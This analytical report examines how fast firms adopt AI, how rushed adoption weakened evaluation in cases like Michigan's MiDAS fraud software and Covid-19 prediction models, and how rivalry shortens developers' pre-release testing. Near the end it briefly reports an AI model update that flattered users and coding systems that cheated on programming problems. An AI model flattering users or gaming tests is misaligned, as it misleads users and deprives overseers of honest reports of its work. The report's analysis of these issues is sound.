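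Adoption sped up during 2026. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in the first survey with the new question to 24.6 percent in the one that ended on 4 October, a speed of about 0.5. That is close to the speed under the old question, so the faster summer may have been a return to normal after a slow winter rather than the start of a burst. If a speed of 0.6 continued, half of American firms would be using AI in the second half of 2028.

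The Census Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The first two results under the new name were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the change had no obvious effect.

Large firms are adopting AI faster. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated six-survey averages by firm size up to 4 October. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7 percent used AI, up from around 30 percent at the start of the year, a speed of roughly 0.7. The share was 33.5 percent for firms with 100 to 249 employees, 21.1 percent for those with five to nine, and 23.3 percent for the very smallest. According to Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of the workforce. The number of people working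 at firms that use AI is therefore growing faster than the number of such firms.

A few months of data can mislead. In the summer of 2025, the reported share of the largest firms using AI fell from about 14 to 12 percent, and the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart that appeared to show adoption falling. The rise in 2026 suggests that this was a pause or noise. Someone who saw only the May to October figures could make the opposite mistake.

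### How well firms foresee their own use

Businesses in the same survey also report whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared these expectations with later use. On average, industries' expectations were within two percentage points of actual use, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary of the paper, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then faster, and most recently close to what they expected. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21 percent did.

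Firms may since have adopted AI faster than they expected again. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from December to early May, between 20 and 23 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months. By 1 November, 25 percent were using it.

A regulator could use firms' six-month forecasts as an early warning in ordinary times. But the forecasts are totals for whole industries, which can be accurate even when many firms misjudge their own plans, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. They also come from years without a recession. Firms probably plan on business continuing much as before, so the forecasts would be least reliable during a shock, when a regulator would most need them.

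### Why the estimates differ so much

Other sources give much higher adoption figures than the Census Bureau. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks the share of its customers that pay for AI products. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts this share at 46.6 percent, and the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that it passed half by September 2026. Ramp's index covers only firms that use Ramp, although the St. Louis Fed writes of "all businesses". The index also leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software.

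*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent used AI. Allen compares the American figures from the Atlanta Fed, which worked on the study, with those from the Census survey and a survey of individual workers.

| What the source counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
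| US firms that use AI, Census Bureau | December 2025 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US workers who use it at work every day | November 2025 | 12% |
| US workforce at firms that use language models, according to executives | November 2025 | 54% |
| US workforce at firms that use any AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
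| Firms in four countries, according to executives | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| Ramp's customers that pay for AI | September 2026 | More than 50% |

Allen thinks the figures differ mainly because the sources sample and count different things. The Census Bureau counts a bakery with three employees the same as a bank with 50,000, while the American executive survey gives the bank much more weight. However, the second row of the table, from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, shows that weighting raises the Census figure only from 18 to 32 percent. That is about a quarter of the way to 78, so other causes must account for most of the gap.

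Allen suggests several reasons why the Census survey and surveys of executives give different results. Businesses may still read the Census question as asking about substantial use, while executives may count any use. The person who fills in the government form may not know what colleagues are doing, and about one in ten answers "do not know". Executives may also feel pressure to say that their firms use AI. The low response rate adds to the uncertainty. Only about 10 percent of businesses answered the Census Bureau's detailed questions in the winter of 2025–26, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

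The sources differ less on the speed of adoption than on its level. The share of workers using generative AI on the job rose by 9.7 points in the year to November 2025, a speed of about 0.4, and daily use rose at a speed of about 0.3.

The clearest jump in AI adoption is in Ramp's data, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A new product caused it, not a recession or a labour shortage, which counts against the premise that bursts come from shocks rather than technical readiness. Few firms were using AI when the jump began, so a mistake would have affected few of them. The St. Louis Fed describes the rise since then as steady.

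Adoption has risen more sharply for individual suppliers than overall. Anthropic's growth among Ramp's customers accelerated in early 2026, and it became the most widely paid-for provider in the index, while OpenAI's share levelled off. A smooth total can therefore hide a rush to one company's models. When a firm switches suppliers, what it learned about the old model's faults may apply only partly to the new one.

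Dependence on AI looks much lower when measured by hours of use. Executives in the four-country survey averaged 1.5 hours of AI use a week. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. By that measure, most adopters could have stopped using AI without much disruption.

### Differences between sectors

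The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) lists rates of AI use in the United States ranging from 18 percent in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, to 1.4 percent in construction and agriculture. These figures probably come from the older, narrower Census question. By May 2026 the Census Bureau put the information sector at 39.7 percent, finance and insurance at 33.9 percent and retail at around 14 percent.

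Finance has had one year of unusually fast AI adoption. The share of financial firms using AI to produce their services rose by 127 percent, or 9.3 percentage points, in the year to September 2025. That is a speed of about 0.9, calculated from Allen's figures, compared with 0.55 for all firms. The Census Bureau, using the new question, found no significant change in the sector between December and May.

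Health care and social assistance also has an above-average share of firms using AI, at 27.6 percent in early October compared with 24.6 percent for all firms. But its lead is shrinking, because its average speed of adoption has been under 0.4 since the question changed. Nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

AI has spread mainly through the work around a firm's product, where mistakes usually matter less. Bonney and colleagues found that firms with AI used it most often in sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent), and least often in production, distribution and sourcing. This pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion quite well, despite high adoption in finance and health care, where errors can be very costly. A clinic counts as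 a user if its receptionist drafts letters with a chatbot. The published sector rates don't show how many hospitals let AI influence a diagnosis or a drug dose, and the time left for safety work on those uses depends on that number.

### Adoption without a recession

AI adoption had a speed of about 0.5 in a growing economy, so firms do not need a recession to start using AI. The data include no downturn and therefore don't show how firms would behave in one.

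As a rough benchmark, if output 3 percent below trend slowed AI adoption as much as it slowed adoption of the past technologies that Anzoategui and colleagues studied, the share of firms using AI would rise from 25 percent to 33 percent in a year, instead of to 35 percent. If a recession instead raised the speed of adoption to 2, the share would reach 71 percent. The Census survey would show such a burst within about three months, but confirming an ordinary slowdown could take most of a year.

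Gopinath's forecast concerns jobs at firms that already have AI, so it requires different evidence. In the winter of 2025–26, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 2.0 percent said AI had reduced employment, 2.3 percent said AI had increased it, and the rest reported no change. Two years earlier, the shares were 2.6 and 2.8 percent. In the four-country survey, more than 90 percent of executives reported no effect on employment over three years. Executives expected a 0.7 percent cut over the next three years, while employees in the United States expected a 0.5 percent rise.

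Some companies have publicly linked layoffs to AI, but their announcements are unreliable evidence of its effects, because a company that has lost customers may prefer to attribute its cuts to new technology. The surveys can understate the effects, because a firm that stops hiring juniors may not think of this as a reduction caused by AI. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen since late 2022, while that of older workers held steady or grew. They also cite studies from the United States and Denmark that found no effect on overall employment.

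Gopinath would predict few job cuts in good times, but we would also see few if AI were unable to replace many workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* offers slight support for her view. It found that firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in making it work, were more likely to report that it had reduced employment. If a recession pushed many more firms to do either, job losses could rise quickly without any increase in the share of firms using AI.

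### Firms and countries under strain

Without a national recession to study, the nearest substitute is to compare firms that are doing well with firms that are struggling. If financial pressure made firms adopt AI, struggling firms should use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found instead that firms with better commercial performance used AI more widely and invested more in it. According to *Census Data Shows Smallest Firms Leading Small-Business AI Adoption*, a summary on a website for freelancers, 23.1 percent of employment among firms that use AI is at businesses that rate their performance as excellent, compared with 13.8 percent among firms that don't use AI.

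Makridis, Highfill and Samuels found something similar in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, which compares the same industries across American states. Output had grown more strongly since 2020 where more workers reported using AI. The pattern disappeared when they used the Census survey's industry figures instead, and they call their estimates descriptive, not causal.

These comparisons weaken the claim that hardship drives adoption, but they don't disprove it. Well-managed firms may perform better and also adopt earlier. A struggling firm that adopted AI and recovered would appear in the data as a successful user, and one that adopted it and failed would not appear at all. A firm struggling in a healthy economy also faces different conditions from firms in a recession, when dismissed workers have few other job offers and rivals are cutting costs too.

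Comparisons between countries are even less conclusive. Bengio and colleagues report adoption above 50 percent in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates and below 10 percent in many poorer economies, which suggests that wealth and infrastructure matter more than the need to save money. OpenAI reports that, among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, those in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam use reasoning the most on average. But Plus costs $20 a month, which is a lot of money in those countries, and OpenAI acknowledges that subscribers there may be unusually heavy users.

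### What could make AI different from machinery

The older evidence on adoption is mostly about equipment that firms had to buy and install, often with borrowed money. Most AI users have had no such costs. In the Census Bureau's detailed survey, 64 percent of adopters had changed nothing about the business to use AI. Fifteen percent had trained staff, 15 percent had built new workflows, and just over 1 percent had hired someone with AI skills.

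The low cost of first adopting AI weakens both the credit argument and the pit-stop argument, so first adoption may depend less on the business cycle than it did for earlier technologies. Both arguments should apply better to reorganising a department around AI.

AI also runs on computers, networks and cloud services that firms already have. Bengio and colleagues note that it has spread faster in the United States than the personal computer or the internet did at a similar age. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that 40 percent of adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 percent within three years for the PC. But they object that PCs were expensive and that the comparison ignores hours of use, by which AI may have spread more slowly. Existing infrastructure most affects the time available for safety work when a firm that already uses a chatbot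 gives it access to customer records or payments.

How much work such a firm could suddenly hand over to AI depends on the capability overhang. OpenAI's January 2026 report on the overhang cites the company's own test of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5.2 could complete about 70 percent of them to the standard of an industry expert. Yet among active users at paying business customers, 14 percent had never used OpenAI's reasoning models and 12 percent had never used search. OpenAI's own employees use 15 times as much reasoning in ChatGPT as the typical Plus subscriber, but they build AI for a living, so their habits are a poor measure of what an accountant is missing. The report also promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme through which the company sells the wider use of AI that the report recommends.

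The Census data offer a measure of shallow use from a source that does not sell AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions surveyed. Among firms using generative AI, 85 percent used it to write or edit documents and emails. Like OpenAI's figures, these do not show how much more use would be worthwhile.

Heavy reliance on AI is still rare but may be growing quickly. By Tabarrok's account, about a tenth of adopters said that AI now performed tasks that an employee used to do. Among those firms, the share in which AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4 percent to 7.1 percent in two years. If adopters are 18 percent of firms, roughly one American firm in 800 now relies on AI this heavily. Growth in this group would shorten the time left for safety work much more than another thousand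 firms using a chatbot to draft emails. But the Census Bureau has asked these detailed questions only twice, two years apart, so a burst in heavy reliance could begin and end between surveys.

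## What happened to evaluation when systems were adopted in a hurry

The fourth premise of the safety window argument is that a sudden rise in reliance on AI would leave less time for testing and oversight, which partly determine whether the rise would be dangerous. American firms have not yet adopted AI in that kind of rush, so the evidence comes from other cases, mainly a state government's fraud software and the medical response to Covid-19.

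Like the famous bursts of adoption, these cases are not typical. Courts and researchers studied them because something had gone badly wrong or, with the Covid-19 vaccines, unusually well, so they can't show how often haste weakens evaluation. But they can show which checks people dropped and why, and even one rush in which people kept the checks shows that haste doesn't always lead people to drop them.

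### Michigan's fraud software

The Great Recession pushed unemployment in Michigan to 15.3 percent and put the state under financial pressure. The state cut $3 billion of spending between 2009 and 2011, and by 2010 its Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). State auditors found that the agency had missed overpayments and fraud while struggling with the flood of claims. *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (Michigan Public, 2011) puts the cost at about $260 million.

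The agency responded with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which took 26 months and $44.4 million to build, according to Charette in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. Besides responding to the recession, the agency was replacing a 30-year-old mainframe system and planned to save money by eliminating more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. MiDAS went live on 1 October 2013, four years after the recession had ended.

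In the federal court opinion *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, Lawson (2020) explains how the software identified fraud. It compared people's benefits with the wages their employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost her job. The software would record $500 for every week, and the benefits she drew in the last eight weeks would look like fraud.

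MiDAS then sent questionnaires to claimants, many of whom no longer received benefits, because it went back over six years of claims. It treated people as guilty by default if they did not reply within 10 days online or 14 by post. It did the same if they ticked certain answers, such as "I needed the money", even if they also denied giving false information on purpose. Michigan law defines this kind of fraud as intentional, but the software had no way to determine intent. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. One claimant who had not answered was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

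After a lawsuit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The figures below come from the agency's account of the review, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), except for the numbers of reversals, which are calculated from its percentages.

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed | Number reversed |
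|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, and Charette at more than 34,000. The review is compatible with either figure because it counted cases, and some of the 49,910 people involved had more than one case. According to the Associated Press (2017), the often-quoted 93 percent error rate comes from an earlier stage, which covered about 22,000 computer-only cases.

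According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, most of the people it cleared of fraud had received benefits they were not due, but had not meant to cheat. In other cases, the overpayment appeared only because wages had been averaged. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 percent of the reversals in one batch of cases to averaged wages. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also reports a data-import fault that often left the software without information it needed.

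A shortage of time explains little of this. The agency had more than two years, and testing the system on cases its staff had already decided would probably have exposed the averaging problem. The old system had required a person to decide on each accusation. This was the main check the agency dropped, and it did so on purpose. One contractor recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant" to find fraud. Steven Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had advised against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice went unheeded, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

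Adding people to the process did not fix the problem either. Staff who decided fraud cases could apply the same rules as the software, in which case their review was not an independent check. This helps to explain why the agency later reversed 44 percent of the findings that an investigator had handled.

The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, 18 months after the launch, according to a state audit (FOX 17, 2016). Only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld (Michigan Public, 2016). The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, 22 months after the launch, when staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often. It finished its review two years later and refunded $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people, some of whom had lost their homes. In a separate federal case,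 the appeal court ruled for two agency supervisors because the plaintiffs had not shown that the disputed procedures violated clearly established law (Sutton, 2023).

MiDAS supports the fourth premise only in part. Oversight weakened under pressure, but the agency was short of money rather than time. Charette reports that fraud findings and fines raised its revenue from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year. Because the agency was in debt, it had good reason to want fewer staff and more penalties, and little reason to look for errors, since correcting them would have reduced both its staff savings and its penalty revenue.

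### Prediction models for Covid-19

In the spring of 2020, hospitals had too few tests and beds, and researchers rushed to build models that could diagnose Covid-19 or predict which patients would become seriously ill. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed these models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, which they kept updating. By 7 April 2020, less than four weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, they had found 66 models. They rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias, meaning that its reported accuracy was probably overstated or impossible to judge, and advised doctors not to use any of them.

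The last update by Wynants and colleagues covers studies published up to February 2021. It has 606 entries for models that predict the course or risk of the disease, including 225 tests of existing models on new data. The reviewers rated 545 of the 606 at high risk of bias and 29 at low risk. Two-thirds used too few patients, and more than half measured the model's performance badly or incompletely. About 160 of the new models were nevertheless available in a form doctors could use immediately, such as a web calculator.

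Even studies at low risk of bias show why outside testing matters. A common measure of such models is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the bad outcome than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In these studies, the models scored between 0.77 and 0.93 during development, and between 0.56 and 0.78 when tested on other data.

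Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, did a similar exercise for models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 papers, examined 61 in detail after removing the irrelevant and poorly documented ones, and judged none of the models fit for potential clinical use. Some papers had used children as the healthy comparison group, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Many relied on public image collections that anyone could contribute to, with no guarantee that the patients labelled as having Covid-19 had it. Only 13 of the 61 reported a test on data from a different source, and one of those tests inadvertently included images from the model's training data.

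Most of these models were only described in research papers and were never used on patients, so the two reviews are evidence about the quality of testing, not about harm. The reviews also don't compare these models with ones from calmer years, so they can't show how much of the poor work was due to haste. Wynants and colleagues' updates suggest that haste was not the whole cause, since 90 percent of the entries were still at high risk of bias even after researchers had almost a year to work.

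The results are too old to show what medical AI can do in 2026. But the faults the reviewers found were in how people chose patients and measured success, and a more capable model doesn't correct those.

### A score that hospitals already had

Before the pandemic, Epic Systems, the company behind the electronic records of many American hospitals, had already supplied some of them with a Deterioration Index. The index predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care. More than 100 hospitals had it, and doctors used it widely for Covid-19 patients before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Because the software was already running, hospitals could start using it almost as soon as they decided to, which is how a capability overhang can lead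 to a sudden burst of deployment.

The skipped check would not have taken long. Doctors at one large academic hospital studied the Covid-19 patients admitted there between 9 March and 7 April 2020 and had results within weeks. The index scored 0.76 on the measure described above, in 174 patients.

Later studies mostly agreed with Epic's own figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies of the index, covering patients with and without Covid-19, and found an average of 0.79, compared with the 0.80 Epic had reported. Some of the pooled results were poor, including 0.63 in one group of 500 Covid-19 patients. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) found that the index discriminated poorly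 when judged over a whole hospital stay, and worked less well for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

Hospitals that relied on the index in March 2020 took a risk, since nobody knew whether it worked, and for many of them the decision seems to have turned out well. An untested system may still work, and with beds running out, using an untested score may even have been better than using none. Continuing without a test once there were enough patients to run one is harder to defend.

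### Two decisions by the same regulator

In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made opposite choices about vaccines and antibody tests, which are blood tests that look for signs of a past infection. On 16 March it allowed companies to sell antibody tests without its review, as long as they checked the tests themselves and notified the agency. By the end of April more than 100 tests were on the market, and some turned out to be inaccurate. On 4 May the FDA reversed the policy for commercial manufacturers and gave them ten business days to apply for authorisation and submit their data. Its officials later acknowledged that the March policy had been flawed.

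Small errors in such a test matter a great deal when few people have had the disease. Suppose 5 percent of people have been infected, and a test detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 people, 45 get a correct positive result and about 48 get a false one. More than half of the people who test positive have therefore not had the virus, and they may take fewer precautions because they think they have.

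The FDA took seven weeks to reverse its policy on antibody tests, while Michigan took 22 months to switch off its automatic fraud decisions. The antibody tests were much easier to check, because a laboratory could try them on stored blood samples whose status it already knew. The FDA also had less to lose by admitting the error, since it was not earning money from the tests.

The FDA insisted on evidence before it authorised Covid-19 vaccines. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020. In late July, Pfizer and BioNTech began the final stage of their trial with about 44,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. Moderna began its own final stage on the same day with about 30,000. In October, despite political pressure for an early decision, the FDA told manufacturers that it wanted at least two months of follow-up for half of the volunteers after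 their last dose. It authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, after eleven months of development instead of the usual ten years or so.

The Covid-19 vaccine trials were as large as many slower trials, and they randomly assigned people to a vaccine or control group. Of the 170 volunteers in the Pfizer–BioNTech trial's main analysis who caught Covid-19, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. General use had to wait for that result. A rush therefore doesn't have to reduce the evidence, so the fourth premise can only be a tendency.

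### Elapsed time and the amount of evidence

The vaccine trials show that a longer evaluation does not necessarily produce more evidence. Much of the usual ten years is spent waiting, because a company finishes one stage of testing, studies the results and raises money for the next stage before it recruits more volunteers. In 2020 the stages overlapped, and companies made doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. They would have had to throw the doses away if it had failed, but governments carried much of that risk by paying for development or promising to buy the doses.

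Earlier research and faster regulatory review also saved time without reducing the number of volunteers. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses since the 2003 SARS outbreak and already knew which protein to target, and they had been developing the messenger RNA method for decades. Regulators examined data as it came in instead of waiting for a complete file.

The pandemic itself also sped up the vaccine trials. A vaccine trial ends when enough volunteers have fallen ill, and infections were very common in the autumn of 2020. If they had been ten times rarer, the same trial would have needed about ten times as long, or ten times as many people, to collect 170 cases. A burst of AI adoption could similarly speed up evaluation, because having many people use a system would reveal its failures sooner. But before the first injection, the trials already had a control group and a rule for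 counting cases. Michigan's agency had tens of thousands of outcomes to learn from, and for almost two years it didn't use them to correct the system.

Some evidence can't be gathered quickly. Two months of follow-up in the Covid vaccine trials could not show how long protection would last, and it later faded. The trials were also too small to reliably detect very rare harms. A side effect that strikes one recipient in 100,000 has only about a one-in-five chance of appearing among 22,000 vaccinated volunteers. In early 2021, after millions of people had received the AstraZeneca vaccine, doctors discovered a rare clotting disorder linked to it. They found it quickly because health services were looking for such reports, and those services could then restrict the vaccine to older people.

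For AI, tests of accuracy on known cases are the easiest to speed up with more money and staff. Studying how employees behave after a year of relying on a system is more like studying how long a vaccine protects, because the time has to pass first. A regulator that wanted to avoid losing this evidence in a rushed adoption would have to start the long-term studies early, using whatever limited deployment existed.

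### Weak evaluation without a rush

Hospitals faced no such emergency when they adopted another Epic product, a model that warns of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when Wong and colleagues published the best-known outside test of it in 2021. The test used data from patients treated at the University of Michigan before the pandemic.

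Patel and colleagues tabulate the results for 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis developed in 6.6 percent of them. At the alert level that Wong's team examined, the model caught 33 percent of these cases, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. In a typical group of 1,000 patients, 66 would develop sepsis, and the model would flag 22 of them, miss 44, and raise false alarms about roughly 160 other patients. Its overall score was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

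Hospitals had years of calm in which to find this out, but most evidently did not, or did not publish what they found. The fourth premise compares a rush with ordinary times, so weak checks in ordinary times make the difference smaller. They don't make the lag safer, because the length of time before a rush matters little if people don't use it.

A shock can also make an earlier evaluation unreliable. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts rose sharply when the pandemic began, even though cancelled routine operations had left the hospitals with fewer patients. Some of those alerts may have been right, since Covid-19 patients were very ill. But a hospital that had carefully chosen an alert threshold in 2019 could no longer assume it suited the patients of 2020. The same would apply to an AI system that a bank tested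 in a boom and then used on customers who were losing their jobs.

### Local testing in hospitals since 2025

Patel and colleagues' review, published in March 2026, combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The scores below use the same scale as before.

| Epic model | Epic's own figure | Average in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
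| Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year or less | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The variation between hospitals matters more than the averages. In one network of nine hospitals, the sepsis model's scores ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. A hospital therefore can't rely on a test done elsewhere, even at another hospital in its network. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals first run a model without showing doctors its scores, and compare those scores with what happens to the patients.

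This need not take long. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 cases of the outcome. At the rate of sepsis in the Michigan study, that means about 1,500 patients, or five weeks of admissions at a hospital that admits 15,000 a year. Epic recommends using data from at least 35,000 visits to adapt the second version of its sepsis model to each hospital, but a large hospital already has that data in its records. The work requires skilled staff more than time. It also has to be repeated for each new version, and when Patel and colleagues wrote, only one outside test of a second version had appeared.

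Many hospitals still use predictive models that they haven't tested on their own patients. In an American Hospital Association survey for 2023, which researchers analysed in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44 percent had tested them for bias. The answers are self-reported and don't show how thorough the tests were.

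In the survey, hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to have tested their models. Richer hospitals may also employ more data specialists, so this doesn't prove that a lack of money causes hospitals to skip tests. But if testing does depend on spare money, a recession would reduce testing at many hospitals at once, including those that weren't rushing.

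## How rivalry between AI developers affects testing before release

The hospitals in those studies were testing models that a supplier had already released. The supplier tests first and decides when to stop. Competition may therefore shorten the safety window both by pushing ordinary firms to adopt a system sooner and by pushing the developer to release it sooner. A hurried release can do damage even if most customers adopt slowly, because early users get a less tested system and people who want to misuse it get it earlier.

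### The cost of another week of testing

While a developer tests a finished model, it earns nothing from the model and may lose customers to other developers. Each week of testing becomes more expensive once a rival launches. If the developer responds by cutting its tests short, the rival then faces the same pressure when testing its next model. Testing can shrink in this way even if every developer would prefer to test for longer.

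Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its model has a serious hidden fault. If the fault exists, each week of testing has a 20 percent chance of finding it, and the developer can then fix it. Another week is worthwhile as long as

chance that a fault remains × 0.2 × loss from releasing it > cost of a week's delay.

Each week that testers find no fault makes it less likely that one exists, so at some point the developer stops testing. The dollar figures below are invented.

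| | Quiet market | Rival launches | Rival launches, faults cost more | Rival launches, harm to others counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a week's delay | $10m | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| Loss from releasing a fault | $500m | $500m | $1,000m | $2,500m |
| Weeks of testing | 7 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Chance of releasing a fault | 6% | 15% | 6% | 3% |

When the rival's launch doubles the cost of delay, testing falls from seven weeks to three. The last column also includes $2 billion of harm to people outside the company. A developer that had to pay for that harm would test for 11 weeks even with a rival on the market.

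Critics of the race argument usually reply that a developer also has a reputation to protect, that courts may hold it liable, and that customers want reliable products. All of these raise the loss from releasing a fault. In the third column, that loss and the cost of delay both double, and the developer goes back to testing for seven weeks. The disagreement is therefore about whether tougher competition raises the loss from a fault more than the cost of delay.

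Concern for their reputation gives developers a strong reason to test for faults that everyone can see. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard made a mistake about a space telescope in an advertisement, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users absurdly. But OpenAI said afterwards that users in small trials had liked the new version, in effect preferring the fault, while some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was off. Customers are also unlikely to notice very rare failures, and a court can act only after someone has been harmed and can show what caused the harm.

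If most of the reward goes to whichever developer launches first, the pressure to release is greatest just before a rival's launch and may ease afterwards. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference.

### Testing times from 2022 to 2025

Google announced Bard about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Bloomberg later reported that employees who had tried Bard had urged the company not to launch it. In December 2025 OpenAI was under pressure from Google, which had just released Gemini 3. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", and The Verge reported that the company had brought forward the release of GPT-5.2. Companies clearly adjust release dates in response to rivals, but neither report shows how many weeks of safety testing the company gave up, if any.

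The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that outside testers had once had months to test a new OpenAI model, including six months for GPT-4, but now had days. According to techyes.pages.dev's *Openai safety concerns agi*, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety when it launched GPT-4o, but another representative acknowledged that it had compressed its safety review to a single week. According to OpenAI's own safety report on its o1 models, outside testers had from early August to mid-September 2024 to test the first version.

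| Model | Release | Time for testing | Whose time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 months | Some outside testers |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1 week | OpenAI's safety review |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | About 6 weeks | Outside testers |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week | Some outside testers |

METR also tested o3, in what it described as a relatively short time. But the table mixes different kinds of testing, and the o1 testers worked partly with unfinished versions, so six weeks with o1 is not necessarily six times as good as one week with the final model. GPT-4 was also the last model in the table that OpenAI finished training before ChatGPT set off the commercial race. That fits the race argument, but four models from one company are weak evidence.

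OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. This is plausible because a developer can easily rerun automated graders on each new version. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, considers this explanation for the whole industry in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He writes that, according to developers' reports, outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better methods explain some of the change, but if they explained all of it, developers should be fixing more of the known or easily discovered problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw its flattering model, and users of several AI coding systems, including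 Anthropic's Claude Code, reported that the systems cheated on programming problems.

Brundage's test is sensible but not decisive. Newer models do more things for more people, so there are more problems to find, and a developer could catch a larger share of them and still release a model with more problems. We would need to know how many problems testers found and fixed before release, which developers rarely publish. The shortening of testing is well supported, but how much of it rivalry caused is uncertain because nobody has a comparison group of leading developers without rivals.

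Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks a fast race may be safer than a slow one if it is open enough, because governments are most likely to misjudge each other while nobody knows how far the technology has advanced. Her argument is about war between states, so it is not evidence that a model tested for only a week has fewer faults than one tested for longer.

### What developers promise if a rival goes ahead

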